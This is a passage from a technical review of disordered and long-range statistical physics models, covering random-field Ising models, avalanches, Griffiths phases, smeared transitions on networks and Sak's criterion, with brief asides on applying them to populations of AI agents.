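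*Path-space moderate deviation principles for the random field Curie-Weiss model* (Collet and Kraaij, 2017) describes a range of parameters beyond the tricritical point with three stable outcomes: an even split and a majority for either opinion. At K = 3 and h = 1.2, for example, a large population that starts with m below about 0.17 returns to the even split, while one that starts higher goes to m = 0.97. Two groups with identical members can therefore end up in very different states because they started at different values of m.

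Strong enough biases rule out a majority in equilibrium. *Large deviations principle for Curie-Weiss models with random fields* (2011) reports that this happens at any noise level once the biases exceed half the coupling. If noise is low, an existing consensus can still last a long time above this limit, because its pull on each dissenter is stronger than the dissenter's own preference until the bias equals the full coupling.

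The shape of the distribution of preferences can matter as much as its spread. Without noise, Gaussian preferences with a spread of 0.6J turn any slight imbalance into a 92 per cent majority. Two equal camps with biases of +0.6J and −0.6J have the same average and spread but stay evenly split. An experimenter who mixes agents from two models with opposite leanings would need to measure each model's bias, because the average would be zero for both distributions.

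A neutral third group can let the population order however strong the two camps' biases are. If a share p of the units has no bias and the camps are so stubborn that they always cancel, only the neutral units respond, so m = p tanh(Km), and they order once K exceeds 1/p. Kaufman, Klunzinger and Khurana (1986) likewise found, in *Multicritical Points in an Ising Random-Field Model*, that order persists at low temperature in arbitrarily large fields. When p exceeds a quarter, the blurred distribution has no dip at zero for any h. *Tricritical Points in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model in the Presence of Discrete Random Fields* cites Mattis's result that the tricritical point disappears at this same value of p, although other analyses give slightly different values.

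### The lattice is less sensitive to the distribution

In the random-field Ising model, the shape of the field's distribution seems to matter less on a three-dimensional lattice than in mean-field theory, although mean-field theory usually discards more detail. Fytas and Martín-Mayor (2013), in *Universality in the three-dimensional random-field Ising model*, computed the lowest-energy states of cubic lattices up to 192 sites wide, for four distributions of the field and at least ten million arrangements at each size. The fully connected (mean-field) model predicts a jump at zero temperature for one of these distributions, which had two clear peaks on either side of zero. The results for all four were consistent with a continuous transition with the same exponents, including ν of about 1.38.

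On small lattices, the universality class can appear to depend on the distribution of the random fields. When Fytas and Martín-Mayor compared lattices 16 and 32 sites wide, the two-peaked distribution gave ν = 3.04 and the Gaussian gave 1.48. With lattices 64 and 128 sites wide, the estimates were 1.67 and 1.38. The differences shrink slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the lattice width, and Fytas and Martín-Mayor attribute earlier reports that universality fails to this slow convergence. They did not simulate fields that take exactly two values, a case they treat as a separate, unstable fixed point. With any spread around the two values, the system moves away from that point on larger scales and joins the common class. *Review of recent developments in the random-field Ising model* (2017) reports that universality also holds in four and five dimensions.

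In three dimensions, it is hard even to tell a continuous transition from a jump. Dotsenko's survey quotes a magnetization exponent β of 0.017 from the most precise calculations then available. With that exponent and a proportionality constant of one, the magnetization m would be 0.92 just one per cent inside the ordered phase. By then, experiments and simulations had supported both answers for about thirty years.

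### Avalanches and hysteresis

These results mostly concern equilibrium, which a population under steadily changing pressure may never reach. In *Hysteresis and hierarchies* (1993), Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues studied the random-field model without noise as a uniform field H rose slowly from a large negative value. On a complete graph, each unit switches from −1 to +1 when Jm + f_i + H becomes positive. Its switch raises the pressure on every other unit by 2J/N, which may cause another to switch, and so on. This chain of switches is called an *avalanche*.

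Each switch triggers n = 2Jρ others on average, where ρ is the density of preferences at the current tipping point. While n is below 1, avalanches die out after an average of 1/(1 − n) switches. When n reaches 1, a single avalanche can switch a finite share of the population. For Gaussian preferences, n reaches 1 only if σ is below 0.80J, the same threshold as for spontaneous order.

When σ = 0.5J, 17 per cent of the population switches gradually as H rises to about 0.18J, and one avalanche then raises the share to 99 per cent. The population's state depends on its history, which is called *hysteresis*. Reducing H to just below 0.18J doesn't reverse the change, and the population switches back only when H falls to −0.18J.

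Sethna and colleagues also calculated the distribution of avalanche sizes. An avalanche of s units requires exactly s − 1 other preferences to lie within 2Js/N above the first unit's, spaced so that the chain never breaks. The number of preferences in that range follows a Poisson distribution, and the Poisson probability of getting s − 1 is multiplied by 1/s, the probability that they are suitably spaced. At n = 1, avalanche sizes follow a power law, s^(−3/2). For n slightly below 1, the power law holds up to sizes of about 2/(1 − n)², or 200 units at n = 0.9.

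Simulations on three-dimensional lattices showed the same change from small avalanches to a system-wide one, at a spread of about 2.2 times the coupling between neighbours. They also showed hysteresis on both sides of that point, whereas the fully connected model has it only when there is a jump. *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling* finds that the mean-field exponents are correct in six or more dimensions. In their later review, *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis*, Sethna, Dahmen and Perković caution that the theory predicts the statistics of avalanches but cannot be expected to predict when or where one will occur.

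### Births, mobile phones and applause

*Theory of collective opinion shifts* (Michard and Bouchaud, 2005) applies the driven model to people. Each person makes a binary choice that depends on a fixed personal inclination, a slowly changing common influence F (such as price or technology), and the average choice of everyone else. As F changes, the average choice changes smoothly if imitation is weak but jumps if imitation is strong enough.

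The main prediction is that, across populations just short of a jump, the height of the peak in the slope of m against F should vary as the peak's width to the power −2/3. Let ε be the distance of J from its critical value. Near the steepest point, changes in F and m are related by F ∝ εm + cm³, where c is a constant and both are measured from that point. The maximum slope is therefore proportional to 1/ε. The slope stays near this maximum until the cubic term becomes comparable to the linear one, at m ∝ √ε, so the width of the peak is proportional to ε^(3/2), which gives the power −2/3. Without imitation the power would be −1, because each population completes the same total change and a peak half as wide must be twice as high.

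Michard and Bouchaud fitted peaks to the rates of change in three sets of data.

| Data | Fitted power |
|---|---|
| Birth rates in 12 European countries, 1950–2000 | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in 5 European countries, 1994–2003 | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Endings of applause, 17 usable recordings from one concert studio | −0.64 ± 0.07 |

All three values lie within one standard error of −2/3. The value for birth rates is 2.6 standard errors from −1, and the other two are more than five away. Some applause also stopped within about a second, too fast to resolve against the echo of the room. The model predicts such abrupt stops when imitation is strong. A fourth data set, on crime in US states, was no help because the states had changed in nearly the same way.

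The evidence for imitation is suggestive, but the quoted errors are probably too small. The mobile-phone result rests on five data points. Michard and Bouchaud estimate errors of about 20 per cent in the fitted heights and widths, comparable to the scatter of the points. For applause, they say the quoted error comes from the regression alone. Random errors in the widths also flatten a fitted line, so a true power of −1 would appear closer to −2/3.

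The test assumes that the common influence changes at a similar speed in every country and that imitation is close to its critical strength, as Bouchaud states in a later review, *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012). Differences in speed alone wouldn't produce a power of −2/3, because a faster external change makes a peak higher and narrower in equal proportion, which gives −1. Other mechanisms might produce it. The total change is the same for every population, so a power of −2/3 means that narrower peaks contain a smaller share of it, and a sharp change with a long, slow tail could have that property without any imitation. An audience may also stop clapping all at once because it hears an announcement.

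Michard and Bouchaud call the agreement in each case "perhaps not particularly impressive" and put more weight on the three cases agreeing. The fits do not test whether opinions change in avalanches with the predicted distribution of sizes. Testing this would require records with much finer time resolution. Such records are hard to obtain for birth rates but routine for populations of AI agents, because an experimenter can log every change of opinion.

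## How do rare pockets of unusual units slow or blur a transition?

The Harris criterion does not account for *rare regions*, large pockets of units that are by chance much more favourable to order or activity than the rest. Larger pockets are rarer, but they can stay ordered or active for an extremely long time. Rare regions can therefore have almost no effect, slow the whole system down over a range of parameters, or make a sharp transition gradual.

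### How activity lingers in the contact process

The *contact process* is a simple model of how something, such as a disease, spreads. Each unit is either active or inactive. An active unit becomes inactive at rate 1. While active, it also picks a random neighbour at rate λ and activates that neighbour if it is inactive. Once every unit is inactive, they all stay inactive.

On a long chain, the threshold for lasting activity is λ = 3.298. Below it, the share of active units, ρ, falls exponentially with time. Above it, ρ settles at a positive value, which serves as the order parameter. At the threshold, ρ falls as t^(−0.159). This exponent is one of those that define the directed percolation class. Vojta cites a conjecture by Janssen and Grassberger that this class contains every continuous transition into a dead state like this one, provided the order parameter has one component, interactions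 are short-range, and there are no extra symmetries or conservation laws. For this class, dν is about 1.10, 1.46 and 1.74 in one, two and three dimensions. All three are below 2, so by the Harris criterion even weak permanent differences between units change the critical behaviour.

Vojta and Dickison simulated a chain in which 30 per cent of the units permanently spread activity at a fifth of the normal rate. This raised the threshold, the normal rate needed to sustain activity, from 3.298 to 5.24. Between these two values, the chain as a whole cannot sustain activity, but activity can last a long time in a stretch without slow units, because that stretch is above its own threshold.

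To find how long, consider a pocket of V units. The probability that none of them is impaired is (1 − q)^V, or exp(−pV) with p = −ln(1 − q). Activity in the pocket ends only if all its units happen to switch off before they reactivate one another, and each additional unit makes this less likely by roughly the same factor. The pocket therefore stays active for a time of about exp(aV), where a depends on λ. At time t, the pockets that are still active are those with exp(aV) > t, which means V > (ln t)/a. The share of units in such pockets is roughly

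ρ(t) ≈ exp(−p(ln t)/a) = t^(−p/a).

With q = 0.3, p is 0.36. If a were twice p, the active fraction ρ would fall as 1/√t. After a million time units, about one unit in a thousand would still be active, all in pockets of about 19 units or more. If activity decayed exponentially instead, none would be left by then, even with a time constant of 1,000.

Physicists call this range of parameters a *Griffiths phase*, after R. B. Griffiths, who showed in 1969 that rare regions affect a diluted magnet at every temperature between its own transition temperature and that of the pure material. The exponent p/a is not universal, because it depends on the share of impaired units through p and on the spreading rate through a, which is zero at λ = 3.298 and increases with λ. Power laws appear throughout a Griffiths phase, so although a power law usually indicates a critical point, it is not enough on its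 own to show that a system is critical.

Activity decays differently at the two ends of the range. At λ = 3.298, a pocket is exactly at its own threshold, and its lifetime grows only as a power of its width. Activity falls as a stretched exponential, exp(−ct^0.39), where c is a constant. This is faster than any power of t but slower than an ordinary exponential. At λ = 5.24, activity falls as (ln t)^(−0.382), because the transition is an infinite-randomness critical point. By this formula, activity drops by only about a third between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000,000.

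The simulations support this description well. Vojta and Dickison followed chains of up to ten million units for up to a billion time units, a thousand times longer than earlier work. For spreading rates from 3.5 to 5.1, ρ followed power laws, usually over several orders of magnitude, with an exponent that fell toward zero as λ approached 5.24. At 5.24, the logarithmic law held over almost six orders of magnitude in time. Its exponent was the same for every strength of disorder they tried, including weak disorder, for which earlier simulations on chains of at most 24 units had suggested varying exponents.

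### Why ordinary magnets hardly show it

Pockets in a diluted magnet are shorter-lived, for their size, than pockets in the contact process. To reverse an ordered pocket of width L, a domain wall with an energy proportional to L^(d−1) has to cross it. The lifetime is therefore about exp(sL^(d−1)), where s is a constant, while the probability of the pocket is exp(−pL^d). Repeating the calculation above, the spins' memory of their initial state decays as

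exp(−c(ln t)^(d/(d−1))),

which is eventually faster than any power of t. In a Heisenberg magnet, the pocket's direction can drift without crossing an energy barrier, and the memory decays faster still, as exp(−c√t).

In equilibrium the effect is much weaker. A pocket's response to a small magnetic field grows only as the square of its volume, too slowly to make up for larger pockets being exponentially rarer. Vojta knew of no experiment that had detected the resulting singularity in a classical magnet. Rare regions are therefore far easier to find by watching how slowly a system relaxes than by measuring its average state.

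### Three outcomes

Vojta classifies these effects by whether a pocket could order on its own. The test is to compare the number of directions in which the pocket extends without limit to the *lower critical dimension*, the highest dimension in which the system fails to order. The lower critical dimension is one for the Ising magnet and two for the Heisenberg magnet.

| Can a pocket order alone? | Effect of rare regions | Transition | Examples |
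|---|---|---|---|
| No, its dimension is too low | Very weak in equilibrium | Sharp, with ordinary power laws | Ising or Heisenberg magnet with scattered impurities |
| Not quite, its dimension is exactly the lower critical one | Griffiths phase with power laws | Sharp, with activated scaling | Contact process with scattered impaired units; two-dimensional Ising magnet whose rows differ in strength |
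| Yes | Pockets order permanently | Smeared | Three-dimensional Ising magnet with random layers; contact process with whole lines of impaired units |

Pockets produced by scattered impurities are finite in every direction, so they are zero-dimensional. In the contact process, time counts as an additional dimension because an impaired unit stays impaired. The pockets there are therefore one-dimensional, and one is the lower critical dimension for spreading.

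McCoy and Wu's magnet with random rows is in the same group. A thick stack of strongly coupled rows is infinitely long in one direction, so it behaves like an Ising chain and cannot order. But its response to a magnetic field grows exponentially with its thickness. This growth can outweigh the rarity of thick stacks, so the response of the whole magnet is infinite over a range of temperatures above T_c.

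The classification covers random-strength disorder and assumes that interactions are short-range and that distant pockets do not affect each other. Vojta expects long-range interactions to change the results, so the table does not apply directly to agents that read messages from everyone.

### The layered magnet

A transition is *smeared* if different parts of the system order at different parameter values, so that order appears gradually even in an infinite system. A clear example is a three-dimensional Ising magnet made of layers. All bonds within a layer have the same strength, but the bonds between one layer and the next are either all strong or all weak, at random. A run of layers joined by strong bonds forms a slab of finite thickness and infinite area. Such a slab behaves like a two-dimensional Ising magnet, so it can order while the rest of the magnet is still disordered.

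A slab of L layers occurs with probability exp(−pL), where p now depends on the share of weak bonds. It orders at a temperature below that of the pure magnet, and the difference shrinks with thickness as L^(−1/ν). If t is now the distance below the pure magnet's transition temperature, only slabs thicker than about t^(−ν) have ordered. Even a very weak interaction is enough to align them with each other, and the total magnetization is roughly

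m ≈ exp(−Bt^(−ν)),

where B is a constant and ν ≈ 0.63. If all constants were one, m would be 0.014 at ten per cent below the pure transition temperature and about 10⁻⁸ at one per cent below. The pure magnet would have 0.47 and 0.22. The layered magnet has no critical exponent β, because m does not follow a power law, and the correlation length across the layers never becomes infinite.

Sknepnek and Vojta simulated this magnet with 200 layers, each 280 sites wide, and averaged over 240 random arrangements of weak bonds. The magnetization followed the formula over more than a factor of ten. In one sample, about two per cent below the pure transition temperature, only the thickest slab had a sizeable magnetization, and the next thickest was just beginning to order.

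A smeared transition can easily look like an ordinary one. Physicists first studied a version of the layered magnet in which each spin interacts with every other spin in its layer. They used at most 1,000 layers and fitted the magnetization with a power law whose exponent was unusually large, β ≈ 3.6. A later study of such a model used up to a million layers. Its data were very similar, but they closely matched the exponential formula.

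Whether a transition smears also depends on the symmetry of the units. Random layers do not smear the transition of a Heisenberg magnet, because a two-dimensional Heisenberg magnet does not order. Vojta and Sknepnek point out that defects would have to extend in at least three dimensions to smear it.

### Smeared, or merely small?

A transition is also gradual when the system is small. In a finite uniform magnet, every part goes through the same rounded transition at the same temperature. The width of this rounding shrinks as L^(−1/ν), where L is the magnet's width, so in three dimensions it falls to about a third each time L doubles. A smeared transition stays gradual however many units there are. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by increasing the number of units, N, or by checking whether different parts of the system order at different parameter values.

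Size affects the earliest stage of a smeared transition because that stage depends on the thickest slab in the sample, and larger samples tend to have thicker ones. If a fifth of the bonds are weak, the thickest slab has about 24 layers in a magnet of 200 layers and about 62 in a magnet of a million. The thickest slab also varies by chance, so samples of the same size can begin to order at noticeably different temperatures. Vojta and Sknepnek estimate that the range in which samples differ strongly shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the system's size.

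### Pockets on networks

On a network, a group of nodes forms a pocket only if few links connect it to the rest. *Griffiths phases on complex networks* (Muñoz, Juhász and colleagues, 2010) examined this with the contact process on Erdős-Rényi networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. The networks had up to ten million nodes, with an average of three links each. A share q of the nodes could become active but not pass activity on.

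The other nodes, which spread activity normally, have on average 3(1 − q) normal neighbours. When q exceeds 2/3, this number falls below one and the normal nodes break up into separate clusters. Muñoz and colleagues found a Griffiths phase only in this range of q, at spreading rates above about 4.5. When q was below 2/3, the normal nodes formed one connected network and the transition was ordinary, with activity at the threshold falling as 1/t, as mean-field theory predicts.

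The cluster sizes explain how the exponent varies. The share of clusters with s nodes falls roughly as exp(−0.50s) at q = 0.9, but only as exp(−0.005s) at q = 0.7. Large clusters are far more common at q = 0.7, so activity dies out much more slowly.

Juhász, Ódor and colleagues (2011), in *Rare region effects in the contact process on networks*, studied a less extreme case, in which 90 per cent of the nodes passed activity on at a twentieth of the normal rate instead of never passing it on. These weak nodes connected the clusters, so activity could last at rates above about 10.3. The Griffiths phase remained at rates between about 4.5 and 10.3.

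Muñoz and colleagues also asked whether the pattern of links could produce a Griffiths phase if all nodes were identical. They proposed that this requires a finite *topological dimension*. The dimension is D if the number of nodes within l steps of a given node grows as l^D, and infinite if that number grows exponentially, as in a connected Erdős-Rényi network. In an infinite-dimensional network, a group's boundary is about as large as the group itself, so activity cannot stay confined to the group. When they mixed nodes that had many links with nodes that had few in such a network, they saw no slow decay.

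They then tested the idea on small-world networks, which are rings with added long links. The probability of a link between nodes a distance l apart falls as βl^(−s), and β and s together set the dimension.

| Probability of a long link | Topological dimension | Griffiths phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2l^(−3) | 1 | λ from 2.70 to 2.78 |
| 0.2l^(−2) | 1.2 | λ from 2.65 to 2.81 |
| l^(−2) | 2.4 | None visible |
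| Falls more slowly than l^(−2) | Infinite | None |

For s = 3, the decay at the threshold was consistent with that of a disordered chain, so the irregular links had the same effect as permanent differences between the nodes. For l^(−2), Juhász and colleagues could not rule out a Griffiths phase that was too narrow, or a decay that was too slow, for their simulations to detect.

Small networks can also appear to have a Griffiths phase when they do not. Juhász and colleagues simulated the contact process with unequal nodes on networks with a few very large hubs. With 10,000 nodes, activity seemed to decay as a power law over a range of spreading rates. With ten million nodes, this range disappeared and the transition was ordinary. Almost any population of AI agents would be smaller than the 10,000-node network that gave the misleading result.

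### Modules and brains

Brain networks are a natural place to look for pockets because they consist of densely linked modules grouped into larger modules, and so on. Moretti and Muñoz (2013), in *Griffiths phases and the stretching of criticality in brain networks*, built artificial networks with this nested structure and a finite topological dimension. The contact process had a Griffiths phase on these networks, which on one type ran from λ = 2.60 to λ = 2.79. Activating a single node set off bursts of activity, called avalanches, whose sizes followed power laws across the whole range.

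Moretti and Muñoz also measured sensitivity by holding one node active and counting the extra activity elsewhere in the network. This response grew as a power of the network's size throughout the Griffiths phase. Many neuroscientists had proposed that brains operate close to a critical point because sensitivity is greatest there, which raised the question of how a brain stays so precisely tuned. A brain in a Griffiths phase would be highly sensitive over a range of conditions, so it would need less tuning.

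The evidence from real brains is weaker. Moretti and Muñoz simulated a simple spreading model on a map of the links between 998 areas of the human brain, and on the network of about 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Avalanche sizes followed power laws up to a cutoff, with an exponent that changed with the spreading rate. But Juhász and colleagues obtained their misleading result on a network ten times as large as the human map, so these power laws may be misleading too. Because the activity was simulated on the brain's wiring, the results also do not show that actual brains are in a Griffiths phase. The title of a 2025 paper, *Optimal Griffiths Phase in Heterogeneous Human Brain Networks*, suggests that the idea is still current.

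Moretti and Muñoz argued that pockets have to come in many sizes to produce a power law, so modules of a single size are not enough. Li (2016) found in *The Griffiths Phase on Hierarchical Modular Networks with Small-world Edges* that a finite dimension and a hierarchy are not enough to produce a Griffiths phase either. Li replaced each node of a regular hierarchical network with a small, fully connected group. When single links joined the groups at every level of the hierarchy, the transition was ordinary. A Griffiths phase appeared only when the probability of a link fell exponentially with each higher level, and even then only over a narrow range of spreading rates.

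A later study contradicts part of the 2013 argument. Cota, Ódor and Ferreira (2018), in *Griffiths phases in infinite-dimensional, non-hierarchical modular networks*, linked between 1,000 and 30,000 modules at random. Each module had 1,000 nodes but only about five links to other modules. These networks have no hierarchy and an infinite topological dimension. Activity nevertheless decayed as a power law at spreading rates from 0.089 to just below 0.12, with exponents that did not change as the number of modules grew. (The rates are lower than in the contact process because in this model a node can activate each of its neighbours at rate λ.)

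A Griffiths phase still required differences between nodes. Cota and colleagues found none when every node had four links and the same recovery rate. It appeared when recovery rates were very unequal, but was weak or absent in some networks when they were moderately unequal. Moderate variation in module size narrowed the range, and very large variation eliminated it, because a single module could then contain much of the network and determine how the whole behaved.

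Isolation therefore seems to matter more than dimension, although the two usually go together. Cota and colleagues' modules have a fixed size, which limits how long each can stay active, so the power law may eventually end. But activity in a pocket of 1,000 nodes can outlast any practical simulation, so whether the power law eventually ends would make no difference to an experiment of limited length.

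### Smearing on networks

Some networks seem to contain pockets large enough to stay active permanently. *Slow dynamics of the contact process on complex networks* (Ódor, 2013) reviews simulations on tree-shaped networks with hubs, where each link's strength depended on the nodes it joined. The results looked like a Griffiths phase at first, but as the networks grew from 4,000 to ten million nodes, activity stopped falling and levelled off at a positive value. Ódor takes this as a sign of a smeared transition, in which some parts of the network sustain activity on their own.

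In *Smeared phase transitions in percolation on real complex networks*, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2018) looked for smearing in four networks: an American and a Polish power grid, the boards of directors of Norwegian public companies, and the users who vouch for one another in an encryption system called PGP. They studied percolation, in which each link is kept with probability f and otherwise deleted. The order parameter is the share of nodes in the largest connected group. In a large uniform network, this share rises from zero at a definite value of f.

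They first tried three standard ways to locate the threshold: the variance in the size of the largest group, the average size of the other groups, and the size of the second-largest group. On a random network of 1,000 nodes with ten links each, all three peaked near f = 0.1, the theoretical threshold. On the real networks, the measures often peaked at different values of f, and the peaks were broad. Some measures peaked twice, and the average size of the other groups sometimes did not peak at all.

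To find out why, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard calculated for each node i the probability P_i that it belongs to the largest group. In a uniform network, P_i rises steeply at the same value of f for every node. In the Polish grid, different sets of nodes joined at very different values. The average of P_i is just the order parameter, so the researchers used its standard deviation σ across nodes to define a *local susceptibility*,

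χ_local = d²σ/df².

It is large where the differences between nodes begin to change quickly. In the Polish grid, its peaks matched two main transitions. The ordinary susceptibility had not shown the first of these.

Two artificial networks helped explain the pattern. One had a dense core inside a sparse periphery. The core connected first and the periphery followed, so P_i increased with f for every node. The other had two small, dense modules, each joined to a large, sparse one by a single link. Nodes in a dense module were likely to belong to the largest group at first, but became less likely to once the sparse module connected and outgrew the dense ones. The Polish grid also had curves that rose and then fell, which suggests it contains weakly linked modules.

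Whether such a transition counts as smeared depends on how we imagine the network growing. When Hébert-Dufresne and Allard enlarged all parts of the artificial networks together, the differences between nodes persisted. When they enlarged only the largest part, with or without adding more small modules of a fixed size, the differences shrank as N grew. There is only one Polish grid, so nobody can say which kind of growth is the right comparison, and Hébert-Dufresne and Allard accept that finite size might explain all their results. Even if the differences persist, a few large parts that connect one after another would give a series of separate transitions, whereas the layered magnet, with its endless variety of slabs, has a continuous one.

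### Complete graphs and teams

On a complete graph where no unit has a negative coupling, no pocket can order before the whole population does. If n of the N units each have coupling K and the others are evenly split, the n units respond to their own average opinion with an effective coupling of only Kn/N, so they can sustain a majority only if Kn/N exceeds 1. The average coupling of the whole population is at least Kn/N, so it then also exceeds 1, which is the threshold for the whole population to order. In a group of 100, for example, a pocket of ten units would each need a coupling above 10, and this alone would be enough to order the group.

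The contact process on a complete graph behaves the same way. Each unit is exposed to the same average activity, and if units differ only in how strongly they spread it, the threshold depends only on their average spreading rate. De Marzo and colleagues' fully connected groups of agents therefore could not have a Griffiths phase of this kind. Disturbances that hit all units at once can still slow relaxation, but this is a different effect that doesn't require pockets.

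A population of agents split into loosely linked teams could have a Griffiths phase. Suppose agents read every message from their own team but few from other teams, and that they repeat a false claim to each other and occasionally drop it. The claim would then spread much like activity in the contact process. It would soon disappear from most teams, but it could last a very long time in a large team whose members happened to repeat claims readily. If the share of such teams with V members fell as exp(−pV), and the claim's lifetime in them grew as exp(aV), the share of agents still repeating the claim would fall as t^(−p/a).

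Opinions could be just as persistent. A fully connected team has no surface where a domain wall could form, so its majority can reverse only by passing through an even split. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of members, as in the contact process, whereas in a magnet it grows exponentially with the area of the wall. But the teams would have to be well isolated. In the fully connected model, a team with K = 1.5 can hold its majority only while the opposing pressure from outside, measured as a bias, is below about 0.2.

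The outcome also depends on how the population grows. If teams keep a fixed size and their number increases, every pocket is finite, so the population can show at most a Griffiths phase. If the number of teams is fixed and each gains members, every team approaches its own sharp threshold, and the population orders in steps.

None of these studies of Griffiths phases and smearing used language-model agents, so the predictions for teams rest on much simpler models. Pockets could form on De Nobili's square lattice, but only if the agents also differed permanently in how strongly they respond. A convincing test would need many teams, and it would have to find power laws whose exponents change with the strength of conformity but not with the number of teams.

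## How does the range of interaction change the exponents?

De Nobili's agents respond to four neighbours, and De Marzo and colleagues' agents respond to everyone. Many populations lie between these extremes, because distant members influence one another but count for less than near ones. The standard model of this has a coupling that falls with distance r as

J(r) ∝ 1/r^(d+σ),

where d is the dimension and a smaller σ means a longer reach. The number of units at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so a unit's total coupling to everything beyond a distance R is proportional to R^(−σ). This total is finite only if σ is positive. Behan, Rastelli and colleagues (2017), in *Long-range critical exponents near the short-range crossover*, therefore require σ > 0 for an infinite system to be well defined.

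### Three regimes

A magnetization that varies gently in space, as a wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength), has more energy than a uniform one. With short-range coupling, the extra energy is proportional to k², because neighbouring spins differ by an amount proportional to k and the energy depends on the square of the difference. Long-range coupling adds a term proportional to k^σ, which comes from pairs of spins about a wavelength apart. If σ is below 2, this term is much larger than the k² term at long wavelengths.

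In mean-field theory, the response to a weak field of wavenumber k is proportional to 1/(t + k^σ), where t is the distance from the transition. The two terms are equal at a wavelength of about t^(−1/σ). This is the correlation length, so

ν = 1/σ.

At the transition only k^σ remains, and correlations fall with distance as r^(−(d−σ)). Physicists write this power as r^(−(d−2+η)), which defines the exponent η, so

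η = 2 − σ.

Brezin, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi (2014), in *The crossover region between long-range and short-range interactions for the critical exponents*, derive the same values of ν and η from a model whose spins have very many components.

Mean-field theory leaves out the interactions between fluctuations. As we zoom out, these change with a growth rate of y = 2σ − d, according to Li, Chen and Deng (2026), in *The 4-ε Expansion for Long-range Interacting Systems*. They fade if σ is below d/2, and mean-field exponents are then correct. Putting σ = 2 into this condition gives d = 4, the upper critical dimension of short-range magnets. For the Ising model, the regimes are:

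| Exponents | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | σ below 1/2 | σ below 1 | σ below 3/2 |
| Vary with σ | 1/2 to 1 | 1 to 7/4 or 2 (disputed) | 3/2 to 1.96 or 2 (disputed) |
| Short-range | No transition | Larger σ | Larger σ |

In the mean-field regime, only exponents that involve distance depend on σ. The order parameter grows as √t, and the susceptibility exponent ν(2 − η) equals 1 for every σ. In the middle regime, the other exponents also depend on σ, and nobody has a closed formula for ν.

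Increasing the range of interaction has roughly the same effect as raising the dimension, because each unit can influence more others. Sarkar, Defenu and Enss (2025), in *Long range to short range crossover in one dimension*, compared long-range walks on a line with short-range walks in the matching higher dimension. The susceptibility exponents differed by about 3 per cent when the matching dimension was three and by 5 to 6 per cent when it was two. The middle regime therefore has new universality classes, one for each value of σ.

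Chains of trapped ions follow a quantum version of the Ising model, and experimenters can tune the range of interaction in them. Rong (2026) notes in *Crossover duality for the quantum long-range Ising chain* that most experiments have used couplings that fall roughly as 1/r, which is on the mean-field side. Shortening the range weakens the coupling and makes the experiment harder, so the middle regime is at the limit of what experimenters can measure.

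### A transition that short reach forbids

A short-range Ising chain does not order at any temperature above absolute zero. A wall between a stretch of up spins and a stretch of down spins adds a fixed energy, but in a chain of length L it can sit at any of L places, which gives it an entropy proportional to ln L. In a long enough chain, the effect of this entropy outweighs the energy, so walls always appear.

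Long reach changes the energy of the wall. There are r pairs of spins at distance r on opposite sides of it, and each adds 2J/r^(1+σ), which gives a total of

2J(1 + 2^(−σ) + 3^(−σ) + …).

For σ = 2, the total energy of a wall is 3.3J, however long the chain. For σ = 1/2, pairs up to 100 sites apart contribute 37J, and pairs up to 10,000 sites apart contribute 397J. When σ is below 1, the energy grows as a power of L and eventually exceeds any multiple of ln L, so walls between long stretches are rare at low temperature. Dyson proved in 1969 that such chains order. At σ = 1, the wall's energy and entropy both grow as ln L. Rong notes that the chain still orders there, but its magnetization jumps at the transition.

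Percolation on a line has the same boundary. An infinite cluster of linked sites can form before every pair of neighbours is linked only if σ is at most 1 (Hutchcroft, 2025, *Dimension dependence of critical phenomena in long-range percolation*).

### Fisher, Ma and Nickel against Sak

Physicists have disagreed for fifty years about where the short-range regime begins. In 1972 Fisher, Ma and Nickel compared k^σ with k² and put the boundary at σ = 2. They also found that η equals 2 − σ to the order they could calculate. If this were exact, η would fall to zero as σ approached 2 and then jump to its short-range value, which is 1/4 in the two-dimensional Ising model.

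Sak removed the jump in 1973. Fluctuations in a short-range magnet turn k² into k^(2−η), so k^σ has to compete with that power, and it loses once σ exceeds 2 minus the short-range η. Growth rates lead to the same result. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a magnetic field acts on single spins and has y = 15/8. Long-range coupling acts on two spins at once and weakens with distance as r^(−(2+σ)), so its growth rate is

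y = 2 × 15/8 − (2 + σ) = 7/4 − σ.

The long-range term, k^σ, is irrelevant if σ is above 7/4. Sak argued that short-distance fluctuations can generate terms like k² but never k^σ. In that case the long-range term keeps its form, and η = 2 − σ is exact up to σ = 7/4, where η reaches 1/4 without a jump.

### What the simulations measured

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Sak's criterion for statistical models with long-range interaction*, simulated the two-dimensional Ising model on lattices up to 8,192 sites wide. Sak's criterion predicts η = 0.25 for every σ from 1.75 upwards. They measured 0.335 at σ = 1.75, 0.293 at 1.875, 0.273 at 2 and the predicted 0.250 at 2.5. The exponent ν stayed close to 1 throughout, so it could not show whether the criterion holds.

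Xiao and colleagues also measured R_p, the probability that a cluster of linked spins wraps around the lattice in both directions minus twice the probability that no cluster wraps. In the short-range class, R_p is zero at the transition. It was −0.34, −0.21 and −0.07 at the same three values of σ, and consistent with zero at σ = 2.2 and 2.5. They conclude that the boundary is at σ = 2 and that η jumps slightly there.

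Much the same group had found this pattern in percolation. In *Two-dimensional percolation model with long-range interaction*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated lattices up to 16,384 sites wide and measured η, ν, R_p and the length of the shortest paths through clusters. All four differed from their short-range values at σ = 2 and below. But the smallest σ they simulated above 2 was 2.2, so the jump at exactly 2 is an inference.

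Sarkar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, a walker that makes jumps of random length along a line and never revisits a site. The model's short-range η is 1, so Sak's boundary is at σ = 1, far from 2. They measured η, ν and the susceptibility exponent γ in walks of up to 10,000 steps. Below σ = 1, η followed 2 − σ closely. At σ = 1.5, the estimates of γ approached the short-range value of 1 as the walks grew longer. A fit that assumed this limit gave a correction that shrank as N^(−0.533) for walks of N steps, compared with the N^(−0.5) that Sak's theory predicts.

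This is good evidence for Sak's prediction in one dimension, but it does not directly contradict the two-dimensional results. One dimension may also be a special case. Li and colleagues put the boundary at σ = 2 in higher dimensions, but in their scheme σ = 1 is still a dividing line for chains, because ordinary spin chains stop ordering there.

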